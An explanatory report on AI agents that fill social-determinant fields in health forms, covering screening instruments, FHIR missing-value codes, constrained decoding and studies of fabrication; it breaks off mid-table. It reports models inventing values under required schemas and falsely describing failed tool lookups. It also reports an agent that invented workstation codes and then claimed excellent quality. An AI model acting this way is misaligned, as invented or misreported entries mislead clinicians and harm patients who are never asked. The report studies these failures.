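# AI agents that fill social-determinant fields in structured forms without a source

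## Social-determinant fields and what counts as a source for them

Social determinants of health are the non-medical conditions that affect a person's health, such as housing, food, money, transport, work and social contact. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, cite estimates that unmet social needs account for 30 to 55 percent of health outcomes. They also note that clinicians mostly record these conditions in free-text notes, so the record's structured fields, which software can count and sort, tend to have gaps.

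AI agents have begun to fill gaps in structured forms. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools and writing to records. Given the transcript of a phone call and an assessment form, it can complete the form. Social-determinant fields cover a person's living conditions. When nobody has supplied the answer to one, the agent may record it as unknown, or it may enter something plausible, such as "no food insecurity" for a patient whom nobody asked about food. A later reader cannot easily tell that entry from the patient's own answer.

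### Who asks, and what they ask

Physicians, nurses, social workers, case managers and community health workers all collect this information, and patients supply some of it on paper or a tablet. Much of it comes up in nurse care management. In this work, a nurse employed by a clinic or health plan keeps in touch with patients who have long-term illnesses, often by phone, and completes an assessment of their medicines, symptoms and home circumstances. Developers now build agents for that job too.

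Chatbots have also started asking patients about social determinants directly. Anna Maw and colleagues, in *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot* (2026), tested one on 27 invented cases, with a social worker playing the patients. Three raters from the research team rated it positively for accurate interpretation about 98 percent of the time, but for completeness of data capture only 59 percent of the time. Whoever completes a form from such an interview has to decide what to enter where information is missing.

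Most screening relies on short standard questionnaires. The Hunger Vital Sign, which Tufts University's *Food Insecurity Assessment Questions and Scoring for Healthcare* (2026) describes as widely used, has two statements about the past 12 months. The first is that the household worried whether its food would run out before it got money for more, and the second is that the food it bought didn't last and it didn't have money for more. The respondent marks each statement as often true, sometimes true or never true. Children's HealthWatch, the research group that validated the questionnaire, counts a family as at risk if either answer is "often" or "sometimes". The American Academy of Pediatrics, in its entry *Hunger Vital Sign*, lists a sensitivity of 97 percent and a specificity of 83 percent, meaning the questionnaire identifies 97 percent of food-insecure families and correctly clears 83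 percent of the others. Those figures are based on answers that people gave, so they don't apply to an entry that an agent supplied on somebody's behalf.

A broader instrument comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the two large public insurance programs. *The Accountable Health Communities Health-Related Social Needs Screening Tool* (the AHC tool) has ten core questions on housing, food, transport, utilities and safety, and further questions in eight supplemental areas. CMS wrote it for a national trial, in which it planned to screen over seven million people, of whether finding and meeting social needs affects health and costs. Some of the items:

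- "What is your living situation today?" The answers are a steady place to live, a place today but worry about losing it, and no steady place.
- Whether a "lack of reliable transportation" has, at any time in the past year, made the respondent miss an appointment, a meeting or work, or go without everyday necessities. Yes or no.
- "How hard is it for you to pay for the very basics", such as food and heating? Very hard, somewhat hard, not hard at all.
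- "How often do you feel lonely or isolated from those around you?" Five answers, from never to always.

CMS intends people to answer the questions themselves, though a parent or caregiver may answer for them. The items are also narrower than their headings. The transport question, for example, covers appointments and errands missed over a year, so how somebody travelled on one occasion does not answer it.

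### From questionnaire to data field

To fill in a form, a program needs a machine-readable description of it, called a schema. The schema lists the form's fields, the values each one permits, and which fields are required. The software won't accept the form until every required field holds a value. A closed-choice field accepts only values from a fixed list, which programmers call an enum.

HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, a widely used format for exchanging health records, publishes a *Questionnaire Hunger Vital Sign (HVS) Example*. Each of the two hunger questions is a closed-choice field that permits the usual three answers and "Don't know/refused". A third field, "Food insecurity risk", permits only "At risk" and "No risk". None of these fields is required.

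If a patient answers "never true" to the first question and refuses the second, the scoring rule does not classify her as at risk, but her answers don't rule it out. The only honest course is to leave the risk field empty, which the schema allows. If a clinic adapted the form and made that field required, there would be no honest way to fill it in for her.

### Five states behind one field

A yes-or-no question about a need has at least five possible outcomes: the patient said yes, the patient said no, nobody asked, the patient declined to answer, or the patient's reply was inconclusive. Forms often merge these. The AHC items quoted above have no option for "declined" or "don't know", so a blank could mean any of the last three. HL7's version of the Hunger Vital Sign separates a missing answer from "never true", but uses one code for both patients who don't know and patients who refuse. Tick-box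 lists can be worse, since an unticked box may mean either "no" or that nobody asked. CMS avoids this in the AHC question on housing defects by adding a box for "None of the above".

Health-data standards have a finer vocabulary. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* contains 15 codes for why an expected value is missing, and the build of 25 November 2026 still includes the list. Several of the codes, such as the one for positive infinity, suit laboratory devices better than interviews. For social observations, HL7's *SDOH Clinical Care* keeps six: unknown, asked-unknown, temp-unknown, not-asked, asked-declined and masked, which means information was withheld for privacy or security. The five states map onto the standard as follows.

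| What happened | How FHIR can record it |
|---|---|
| The patient said yes | The coded answer |
| The patient said no | The coded answer |
| Nobody asked | not-asked |
| The patient declined to answer | asked-declined |
| The reply was unclear | No exact code: asked-unknown if the patient does not know, temp-unknown if a follow-up should settle it, otherwise unknown |

The last row shows a gap in the codes. HL7 defines asked-unknown as the case where the person asked "does not know the value", but a patient who gives a rambling or ambiguous reply may know it. The general code doesn't show that somebody asked, so a careful record would include the reply next to the code.

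An unknown value is any permitted entry that marks the answer as missing, preferably with the reason. Abstention means entering an unknown value or leaving the question unanswered because the evidence is insufficient.

These distinctions mattered for a hospital quality measure that CMS has since dropped. According to a summary by MHA, a hospital association, hospitals reported the share of adult inpatients they had screened, excluding those who opted out. A patient whom nobody asked therefore counted against the hospital, but one who declined did not. Hospitals could not calculate the share correctly from records that left the same blank for both.

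### Where the entries go

The most immediate use is referral. CMCS's *AHC Health Related Social Needs Screening Questions* (2025), a working form built on the AHC tool, opens with a consent box and a notice that staff may share members' answers with health plans and social services organisations to determine whether they qualify for free non-medical services. Members may refuse, but then nobody can check whether they qualify. Analysts also use social data for risk stratification, which means sorting patients by their likelihood of a bad outcome, and Wang and colleagues designed their labels partly for this purpose.

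Entries can also become diagnosis codes. The US version of the International Classification of Diseases has "Z codes" for social circumstances such as homelessness. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), coders may base these codes on notes by clinicians other than the one responsible for the patient's diagnosis, and should check with that clinician when the notes conflict. A guide from CMS (2023) accepts the patient's own report once a clinician has signed off on it, and limits the codes to cases where the documentation specifies a problem or risk factor that influences the patient's health. RACmonitor's *Social Determinants of Health* repeats the CDC guidelines' example that living alone does not justify the code for problems related to living alone unless something like an acute injury makes it a problem.

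In its rule for fiscal 2024, CMS raised three homelessness codes to a severity level that could increase the payment for a hospital stay, and it did the same for seven more housing codes the year after, according to the trade site HCC Buddy's *FY2027 IPPS moves 10 housing Z codes from CC to NonCC* (2026). CMS reversed these changes from 1 October 2026, according to AHIMA's *CMS Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* (2026).

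Quality measurement has also partly retreated. CMS removed its two social-needs screening measures from hospital inpatient reporting (Quality Reporting Center, *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program*, 2026), and then from the outpatient, rural emergency and surgical-center programs (ICD10monitor, *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule*). Health plans still report a measure from the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA) that gives the share of members screened for food, housing and transport needs, and the share of those with a need who received a matching intervention within 30 days. NCQA's *Social Needs Screening and Intervention (SNS-E)* (2025) requires English-language screeners to use the standard questions verbatim. NCQA experimented briefly with billing and diagnosis codes, then announced in *Social Need Screening and Intervention* (2025) that it would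 again base the measure on coded questionnaire answers. If an agent enters one of these answer codes when nobody has asked the question, the plan's figures would include a screening that never took place.

### What a wrong entry does, and how a patient can correct it

Suppose an agent answers "never true" to both questions on the Hunger Vital Sign for a woman who is skipping meals. She screens as not at risk and gets no referral, and to the next nurse who opens the record, it appears that someone has already asked her. If the agent instead records food insecurity for a woman who has enough to eat, she gets a referral she does not need and a label that other clinicians can see.

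In *Patient and clinician acceptability of automated extraction of social drivers of health*, an interview study by Xie, Spice and colleagues at the University of Washington, patients and clinicians raised versions of both worries. The researchers showed 19 primary care patients with social needs and 14 clinicians storyboards of an imagined system that would find social needs in old clinical notes and suggest them to the clinician. Both groups found the idea moderately acceptable, with mean ratings of 3.9 out of 5 among patients and 3.6 among clinicians. Patients accepted it most readily for substance use and least for employment, which they thought had little to do with their care. Some patients liked that they might not have to retell painful histories, and clinicians saw a chance to make fewer assumptions about whom to ask.

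Participants raised more objections than benefits. Patients feared that an error in an old note would persist, that clinicians they had never met would judge them, and that the data might affect their insurance coverage or access to care. Most of the clinicians worried that incomplete or outdated information would seem more objective than it was. Members of both groups expected clinicians to rely on the suggestions and stop asking patients. Xie and colleagues recommend showing the original sentence and its date beside each suggestion, and propose letting patients check the extracted information through an online portal. The sample was small and English-speaking, and participants were reacting to a hypothetical product. That product drew its suggestions from the notes, and the study did not test how people would regard entries without a source.

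The federal privacy rule, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, gives US patients the right to have a provider or insurer amend information in their records. The organisation must act on a request within 60 days or explain the delay in writing, according to MICA's *Requests for Amending Medical Records*. If it refuses, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires it to give its reasons in plain language and explain how the patient can file a statement of disagreement or complain. An organisation may refuse because it did not create the record, which can complicate a correction once an entry has passed from one provider to another. The larger obstacle is that the patient has to know the entry exists, and a patient who was never asked about food has little reason to check her record for an answer.

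### Grounded and ungrounded entries

In this report, a source is the passage in a transcript, chart or questionnaire that a reader can use to check an entry. An entry is grounded if it is stated in or follows from an identifiable source, and ungrounded if no available source supports it. If a patient ticked "often true" on a hunger question, "often true" is grounded because she stated it, and "At risk" is grounded because it follows from her answer under the scoring rule.

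Wang and colleagues tried three standards of support when they had language models extract social facts from notes: a strict one that demanded explicit evidence, a balanced one that also accepted strong implication, and a liberal one that accepted whatever seemed reasonably likely from the context. "States or entails" is close to the strict standard. The liberal standard may suit a researcher who wants to miss as few cases as possible in a large population, but it is a poor standard for a field that others will read as one woman's answer. Even an explicit statement can fail to support an entry. "Her sister was evicted last year" is explicit about housing, but it doesn't support an entry in the patient's own housing field. Wang and colleagues had their annotators mark whether each mention was current, whether it concerned the patient or somebody else, and whether it was hypothetical or uncertain.

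Whether an entry has a source is separate from whether it is true. If nine in ten of a clinic's patients have steady housing and an agent enters "steady place to live" for every patient, an audit that compared the entries with the facts would score the agent at 90 percent, even if none of the entries had a source. All of the errors would fall on patients without steady housing, the people the question is meant to help.

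Inferences can still go in records if they are labeled. A nurse who reads "Possible transport difficulty, inferred from a remark, not confirmed" can ask about it, whereas "Transport difficulty: yes" looks like an answer someone already gave. However, the label can be lost when the record is coded. Under the CDC guidelines' rules for diagnoses, outpatient coders should not code anything documented as "probable" or "suspected", but for inpatient stays, hospitals should code a diagnosis still uncertain at discharge as if it were established.

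### One call, five fields

In the running example, which is invented, a care manager phones a 58-year-old woman on public insurance and talks with her for four minutes. The woman says only one thing about her living conditions, that her nephew drove her to her last appointment, and the care manager asks none of the form's social questions. An agent then receives the transcript and a form with five required fields: housing, food security, transport, financial strain and living situation. On this form, "housing" means whether she has a steady place to live, and "living situation" means whom she lives with. The AHC tool uses "living situation" to mean what this form calls "housing".

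| Field | What the call supports | Grounded entry |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Nothing | Not asked |
| Food security | Nothing | Not asked |
| Transport | Her nephew drove her to one appointment | Not asked, with the remark kept as a note |
| Financial strain | Nothing | Not asked |
| Living situation | She has a nephew; nothing about who lives with her | Not asked |

Transport is the field an agent is most likely to fill from this remark, which establishes only that she got to her last appointment and that somebody drove her. She may have no car and miss appointments whenever her nephew is at work. Or she may own a car but have wanted company, or have been going for a procedure after which patients should not drive. An agent could enter "no problem" because she arrived, or "problem" because she needed a lift. Although one of these entries is presumably true, the remark doesn't support either.

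Her nephew's lifts are no better as evidence of her living situation, since relatives who give lifts often live elsewhere. Her age and insurance come from the chart and make some answers more likely than others. A model's assumption based on facts like these is a demographic prior, and it cannot serve as a source for how hard she finds it to pay for heating. At most, an agent could usefully add a labelled inference to the notes that she may rely on her nephew for transport, based on one remark, and a suggestion that somebody ask her on the next call.

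## How a required field leads a model to invent a value

"Not asked" is the right entry for all five fields in the example, but the agent can enter it only if the schema allows it. The AHC tool's question about living situation has no such option. If a developer made that question a required closed-choice field, the form would have no valid entry for a patient whom nobody had asked.

### From the prompt to an accepted form

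A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software running it selects either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. When an agent fills in a form, its prompt contains the transcript, the field names and the values each field permits. The model then writes the form from top to bottom, usually in JSON, a text format that puts each field's name before its value. Once it has written "housing" and a colon, it has to write a value for housing next.

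Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything the form doesn't allow, such as a sentence explaining that nobody discussed housing. Before the model selects each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a form that fits the schema and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to one. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, describes the worrying outcome as "wrong answer, valid schema".

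Suppose a housing field permits only "stable" and "unstable", and nobody mentions housing during the call. Without that restriction, the model would write "unknown" 80 percent of the time. This figure is invented, and the example assumes that each answer is a single token.

| Answer | Model left alone | Only "stable" and "unstable" permitted | "Unknown" also permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 80% | Blocked | 80% |
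| Stable | 15% | 75% | 15% |
| Unstable | 5% | 25% | 5% |

When the form permits only "stable" and "unstable", the 20 percent probability that the model had given the two values combined is scaled up to 100 percent. The software accepts the form, and the entry "stable" looks the same as it would if the model had given it a 99 percent probability. Adding "unknown" to the list removes this distortion, but a model that gives "unknown" only a 5 percent probability will still enter "stable" or "unstable" nearly every time.

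Real decoders work token by token, which can distort the result further. Suppose the form accepts "unstable" but not "unknown", and the model's vocabulary splits both words after "un". The model puts 85 percent on "un", mostly on the way to "unknown", and the decoder allows it because "unstable" starts the same way. At the next step the decoder blocks "known", so only "stable" can follow. The form is filled in with "unstable" 85 percent of the time, although the model gave that answer a probability of 5 percent. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) reviews several attempts to correct this kind of distortion, in which the output fits the grammar but its probabilities are out of proportion to the model's own.

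Developers use constrained decoding because it prevents malformed output. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced output that fit the schema between 78.6 and 92.9 percent of the time without constrained decoding, and 100 percent of the time with it. But constrained decoding does not ensure that the values are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) tested 21 models, and although every one produced usable JSON more than 84 percent of the time, none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. The benchmark also tested three models with the schema enforced in the decoder, which changed the accuracy of their values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

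A required field can still let the model give no value. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tutor whose schema requires all eight fields but lets four of them be "null", the JSON marker for no value. The model can therefore ask a student a question without quoting a passage.

### One question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this directly by putting the same question about the same input to thirteen models and changing only the format of the answer. The inputs lack the answer by design. In the main set, a social-media post comes with counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply, and the model has to describe how people reacted. It does so in one of three formats:

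- two to four sentences of prose;
- a JSON schema in which every field accepts either "insufficient_evidence" or null;
- a JSON schema with required fields and no such option, including a sentiment field with a fixed list of values, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote.

Usman proposes two measures. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of outputs that give concrete values for the unanswerable fields when the schema requires them and offers no unknown value. The escape utilization rate is the share of outputs that avoid fabrication when the schema does offer one. A short program can score both, since any concrete value for these fields is wrong. Another language model had to judge the prose answers, and it agreed with a second judge 93 percent of the time. To check whether the models were too cautious, Usman also gave them posts with three real replies that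 all pointed the same way.

The table gives the percentage of outputs with invented content. Each figure for a single model comes from 40 trials, except that Opus had 53 in each of the two JSON formats.

| Model | Prose | JSON with an unknown value | JSON, required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
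| Nine open-weight models (range) | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 prose answers. When it had to fill in a required field, it never invented one if it could enter "insufficient_evidence", but did so all 40 times if it could not. In one case, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. Chance cannot explain the gap between prose and required fields, as the 95 percent confidence intervals are 0 to 13 percent for prose and 91 to 100 percent for required fields.

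The Claude models behaved differently from GPT-5.5 and from one another. Haiku never filled in the required fields and instead explained in prose why it could not do so honestly. Opus broke the format in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet invented a reaction 90 percent of the time, whether or not the schema let it avoid giving one. Refusals like Haiku's keep false data out of the record, but the program that receives the form treats anything other than JSON as a failure.

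Usman's main claim, that the form itself causes hallucination, fits GPT-5.5 much better than the other twelve models. Moving from prose to required fields raised GPT-5.5's hallucination rate by 98 percentage points. The next largest rise was 35 points, in one of Google's small Gemma models. Three of the open-weight models already invented a reaction in every prose answer, so their rates could not rise, and the rates for Sonnet and Haiku fell. Most of the open-weight models rarely abstained in prose, and with required fields they stopped abstaining altogether.

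Usman also tried a system instruction, placed ahead of the task, that forbade the models to infer sentiment and told them to say so when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, where the models answered in prose, this cut fabrication from 39 to 4 percent. With required fields, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either of two Gemma models. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from 100 percent fabrication to zero by entering null everywhere, and Opus avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. Usman concludes that the schema overrides the instruction, which would be a problem for a clinic that relies on a line in the prompt such as "do not guess". But this arm had only ten trials per model. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72 percent, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

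The study has other limits. All the items are synthetic and in English. Usman reached the GPT and Claude models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add hidden instructions. Neither of the two domains is medical. Usman expects medical records to give the same result, but nobody has shown that they do. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have directly replicated the study or run the same test on the successors to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

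### Closed lists and free text

Usman's second domain is closer to a care manager's phone call. Its 20 customer-support tickets record the length of the call, the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but they have a note that nobody transcribed the audio instead of a transcript. The schema requires the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a verbatim quote. As before, GPT-5.5 never fabricated when it answered in prose or could choose an unknown value, but it fabricated 100 percent of the time with required fields.

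GPT-5.5's fabrication was concentrated in the sentiment field, a closed-choice field that it filled in for all 20 tickets. For example, it might enter "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 tickets but never invented a quote, because the quote field was free text and it could write "no quote available". A closed-choice field allows an answer like that only if the form's designer included it as an option. Similarly, an agent with a free-text field for transport could write that the nephew drove the patient once and nobody asked about other trips. If the field accepts only "problem" or "no problem", the agent has to choose one and leave that information out.

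However, a free-text field allows an honest entry without ensuring one. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data that had to supply identifiers, such as workstation codes, as unrestricted text. Across 72 tool calls, it made up 43 percent of the identifiers. In one case, a search for an invented code returned no results, and the agent reported that the workstation had no recorded failures and excellent quality. A closed list of real codes would have prevented this error, but a complete list of answers about a patient's circumstances must also include "nobody asked".

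On tickets without the transcript, none of the Claude models invented anything in any format. Given the required schema, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, which a program could read, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included the transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled every required field correctly, so the Claude models had refused because the evidence was missing.

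Sonnet's results are a reason for caution in applying these figures to health care. It made up a crowd's opinion in 90 percent of trials but never made up a customer's words. Usman suggests that Sonnet may have learned in training to treat quoting an individual as more serious than summarising a crowd, and adds that fabrication is unusually obvious when the form demands a verbatim quote. A social-determinant field concerns an individual but rarely requires a quote, so neither result predicts what Sonnet would enter there.

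### When "unknown" is on the list

In the worked example, adding "unknown" to the list solved the problem because the model already favoured that answer. Adding it can fail when the model favours another answer, as Usman's results with enforced decoding show. Five open-weight models filled in the social-media form under a constrained decoder that permitted "insufficient_evidence" for sentiment and level of controversy, and null for the themes and the quote. All five still invented a reaction in every trial. In about 200 outputs, they never used the unknown value for sentiment, themes or the quote. They used it 12 times for controversy, in some cases right after giving a sentiment, three themes and an invented reaction.

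Usman takes this pattern to mean that the models noticed the option and used it only where doing so had no downside for them. The counts show only that the decoder could produce the unknown value and that the models gave it too little probability in the fields that mattered. A simpler reading is also possible, that a count of likes and replies reflects how people felt more than whether they disagreed. Neither reading helps a developer who added the option and expected these models to use it.

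Constrained decoding may make a model abstain less often, even when it permits abstention. Lee tested this on routers, models that choose the right software tool for a request or choose none if nothing fits. He ran three small Qwen3 models, in English and Korean, on 200 requests, once with a suitable tool available and once with that tool removed. The prompt told the model to answer "None" when no tool applied, and the decoder permitted ten tool names plus "None".

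Compared with free generation, the constrained decoder clearly lowered the share of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, and did not clearly raise it in any. The worst case was the smallest model in English, where the share fell from 65 to 35.5 percent. The models also chose the right tool more often in all six combinations, so the constraint had made them more likely to name a tool.

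Part of that loss comes from cutting the answer short, because a constrained decoder also controls where an answer ends. Lee separated this effect by adding a condition in which the model could write anything, but only on one line. For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit alone lowered correct abstention by 20 points. Adding the list of permitted names then raised it by 19.5 points, mainly by turning unreadable answers into readable ones, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown almost no change. In the largest of the three models, the overall effect was smaller, with a loss of 8.8 points in English and no clear change in Korean. Because choosing a tool is a different task from recording a fact about a patient, the study is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in a care assessment.

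The closest test in health care involves insurance rules. In *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, Seo, Kim and Kim (2026) built 222 cases from South Korea's official guidelines on drugs for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. Each of 74 drug regimens has three versions. The patient meets every condition for reimbursement in the first, clearly fails a condition in the second, and in the third nothing rules her out but a necessary fact is missing. For example, one regimen is reimbursable as a second treatment for recurrent cancer, and the third version says that the cancer is recurrent but not which treatment this is. The right answer for the third version is "undeterminable", which the prompt listed and defined alongside "eligible" and "ineligible".

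Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were given the guideline and classified each case three times, and the majority answer counted. They correctly classified 93.2 to 98.6 percent of eligible cases and 86.5 to 97.3 percent of ineligible ones, but only 44.6 percent (GPT-5.4) to 70.3 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of undeterminable ones. Of their 235 errors, 196 (83.4 percent) were definite answers to cases with missing information, which Seo and colleagues call information gap-filling. In 188 of those 196 errors, the answer was "eligible". Only 19 errors were the opposite mistake of answering "undeterminable" when the facts were sufficient.

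Seo and colleagues assigned the label "gap-filling" from the pairing of right and wrong answers alone, so it doesn't show that a model noticed the gap and assumed a value for it. When they read the models' one-sentence reasons, they found that many of these errors arose where the guideline put a condition in a subheading or a footnote. A model that overlooks a footnote can't detect that a fact is missing. This may be why the models recognized 78.9 percent of undeterminable cases for cervical cancer, which has the simplest rules, but 16.7 percent for uterine cancer, where a single regimen can have eleven conditions. Telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference.

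Seo and colleagues used synthetic cases written as tidy lists of attributes, and they expect real records to be harder. Their rule was also strict. A doctor who finds no record of earlier treatment may reasonably infer that there was none, but an insurance reviewer has to treat the missing record as missing evidence. Social-determinant fields need the reviewer's approach, because the absence of any mention of food in a chart does not show that the patient has enough to eat.

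### Why training may favour a guess

Models also answer unanswerable questions when no form is involved. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, and the models replied in ordinary prose. Some questions had false premises, some had no known answer, and some left out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Results varied widely between datasets. On MediQ, a medical dataset, the models almost never abstained when they should have. Larger Llama models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

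The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, but its evidence on training is still useful. The study compared versions of Tülu 3, whose developers publish the model at each stage of training. Abstention generally improved as the model learned from example answers and then from people's preferences between answers, but worsened in the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. On questions with missing context, the kind most like an unasked field, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage, possibly because the examples included few such questions. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the versions without it. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

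One explanation is that most tests of language models reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) made this argument, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) developed it further in *Nature*. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or a blank. If a model has probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and a blank earns zero, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. Of ten widely used tests that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers choose training methods and models partly by their scores on such tests, so a method that makes a model more willing to abstain can appear to make it worse.

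The remedy that both papers propose is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Let *t* be the confidence above which a model ought to answer, and let an error cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75 an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.) A model that is 60 percent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, one that is 75 percent sure breaks even, and one that is 90 percent sure gains 0.6.

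The same arithmetic shows that penalizing errors is not enough to keep unsupported entries out of a form. The agent described earlier, which enters "steady place to live" for every patient and is right 90 percent of the time, would still gain 0.6 points per patient at *t* = 0.75 without having asked anyone. Leaving the field unknown becomes the better policy only when the penalty exceeds 9 points. A record needs protection even from guesses that are likely to be right, and this kind of scoring discourages only those that are likely to be wrong.

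It is less clear how far this incentive explains what models do. Kalai and colleagues tested four models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 4,326 short factual questions. One technique, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree, reduced errors in all four but also lowered their accuracy, as the argument predicts. When the questions stated the penalty for errors, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that ordinary scoring penalises caution and that these models were overconfident, but not that the scoring caused the overconfidence. The Tülu comparison comes closer to showing that cause, since abstention fell at the stage where the reward was for correct answers, but it covers only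 one family of models.

Training on human preferences may have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and that a model trained on their ratings learns to give the confident one. The Tülu results are some evidence against a large effect, because abstention mostly rose during the preference-training stage.

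### Guessing or obeying the format

Usman favours a different explanation, which is that developers train models to treat following a schema as a hard rule and admitting ignorance as only a preference, so a model follows the schema when the two conflict. On this view, the model fills in the form because it was given one, not because it expects its answer to be right. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which describes a system for extracting data from documents, uses "completion pressure" for a similar tendency, in which a model asked for a named field will return a value whether or not the document clearly contains one.

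If a model invents a value only because the format requires one, allowing "unknown" as an answer should be enough to stop it. If the model is guessing, it will tend not to choose "unknown" even when it can, and the clinic will also need rules about sources.

In *PhantomFill*, GPT-5.5 seems to have invented values because the format required them. It abstained almost every time the format allowed it and never when the format did not. Sonnet and most of the open-weight models seem more prone to guessing, since they also invented a reaction in prose, where no form required one. For closed-choice fields, the trials with enforced decoding and no unknown value can't distinguish between these explanations, because the decoder forced the models to pick a value. The trials that included the schema in the prompt without enforcing it are more informative. In those trials, Haiku and Opus showed that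 a model can prioritize honesty over following the format.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a format can also encourage honesty. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked up values, such as a patient's latest haemoglobin result, with a tool that always failed. Under the standard prompt, the model always reported the failure when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but returned something unusable, the model often presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for not having one. The rate of such replies reached 45.3 percent when the tool had replaced the value with the word "redacted". Across all types of failure, the rate was 14.1 percent, and it fell to 0.87 percent when the prompt required the model to write either "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer. The model could evidently tell that the lookup had failed,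 and requiring it to state whether the lookup had worked was enough to make it report the failure. The answers were in prose, so the result may not apply to a form whose other fields still require a value.

Obedience does not easily explain the results on the reimbursement benchmark, since "undeterminable" was a valid answer and the models still missed many of the cases that called for it. GPT-5.4 had the lowest score there, although its successor GPT-5.5 used the unknown value every time in *PhantomFill*. The versions and settings differ, but so does the task. A post without replies is obviously incomplete, while the reimbursement cases require a model to work out from a long document which facts it needs. Some invented entries may therefore come from a failure to detect the gap rather than from guessing or obedience. This cannot explain every case, though, because *Answering the Unanswerable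 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often detect internally that a problem has no solution and then answer it anyway.

The two explanations also overlap. If developers reward a model for valid forms but not for refusals, guessing scores higher than refusing, and the model learns from that scoring to fill in every field. One way to distinguish the explanations would be to keep "unknown" as an option, tell the model the penalty for a wrong entry, and vary that penalty. A model that guesses should enter "unknown" more often as the penalty rises, as the four models did on factual questions, while the penalty should have little effect on a model that only follows the format. Nobody appears to have published that experiment for any kind of form, including those that ask about a patient's food or housing.

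## How assumptions about groups supply the missing answer

A model that fills an empty field has to pick one value over the others, whether it is guessing or the format requires a value. In the running example, the transcript does not help, but the chart gives the woman's age, sex and insurance, and probably her ethnicity, diagnoses and address. In the model's training text, such facts appear with some living conditions more often than with others, so they raise or lower the probability of each permitted value. A demographic prior can enter a record this way even if nobody wrote a rule about publicly insured women.

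A model's assumptions about a group are likely to influence its answer most when it has little else to go on. *ExpertIVS* (2026) describes a system that simulates how individual people in 12 countries would answer questions about their values, using a written account of each person's outlook. Removing the demographic facts lowered its average accuracy only from 90.78 to 90.54 percent. The paper's interpretation is that demographics act as priors when direct evidence is missing. This is plausible, but the experiment removed the demographics and kept the evidence, whereas an agent filling in a field for a question nobody asked has the demographics and no evidence.

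### Accurate rates, stereotypes and defaults

When a model fills in a field from a prior, the value may reflect an accurate group rate, an exaggerated stereotype, or the most common answer overall. Suppose a quarter of a clinic's publicly insured patients run short of food. A model that assigns such a patient a 25 percent probability of being food insecure is using the accurate rate. A model that assigns 60 percent is exaggerating a real difference into a stereotype, and one that enters "no" for every patient, whatever their insurance, is defaulting to the most common answer.

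Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, asked three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, to invent teaching cases about patients with hypertension, diabetes or hepatitis B, including each patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. They compared the 8,289 usable cases with national survey figures. For diabetes, the percentage of patients with each characteristic was as follows:

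| Characteristic | National figure | Ernie | Qwen | Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
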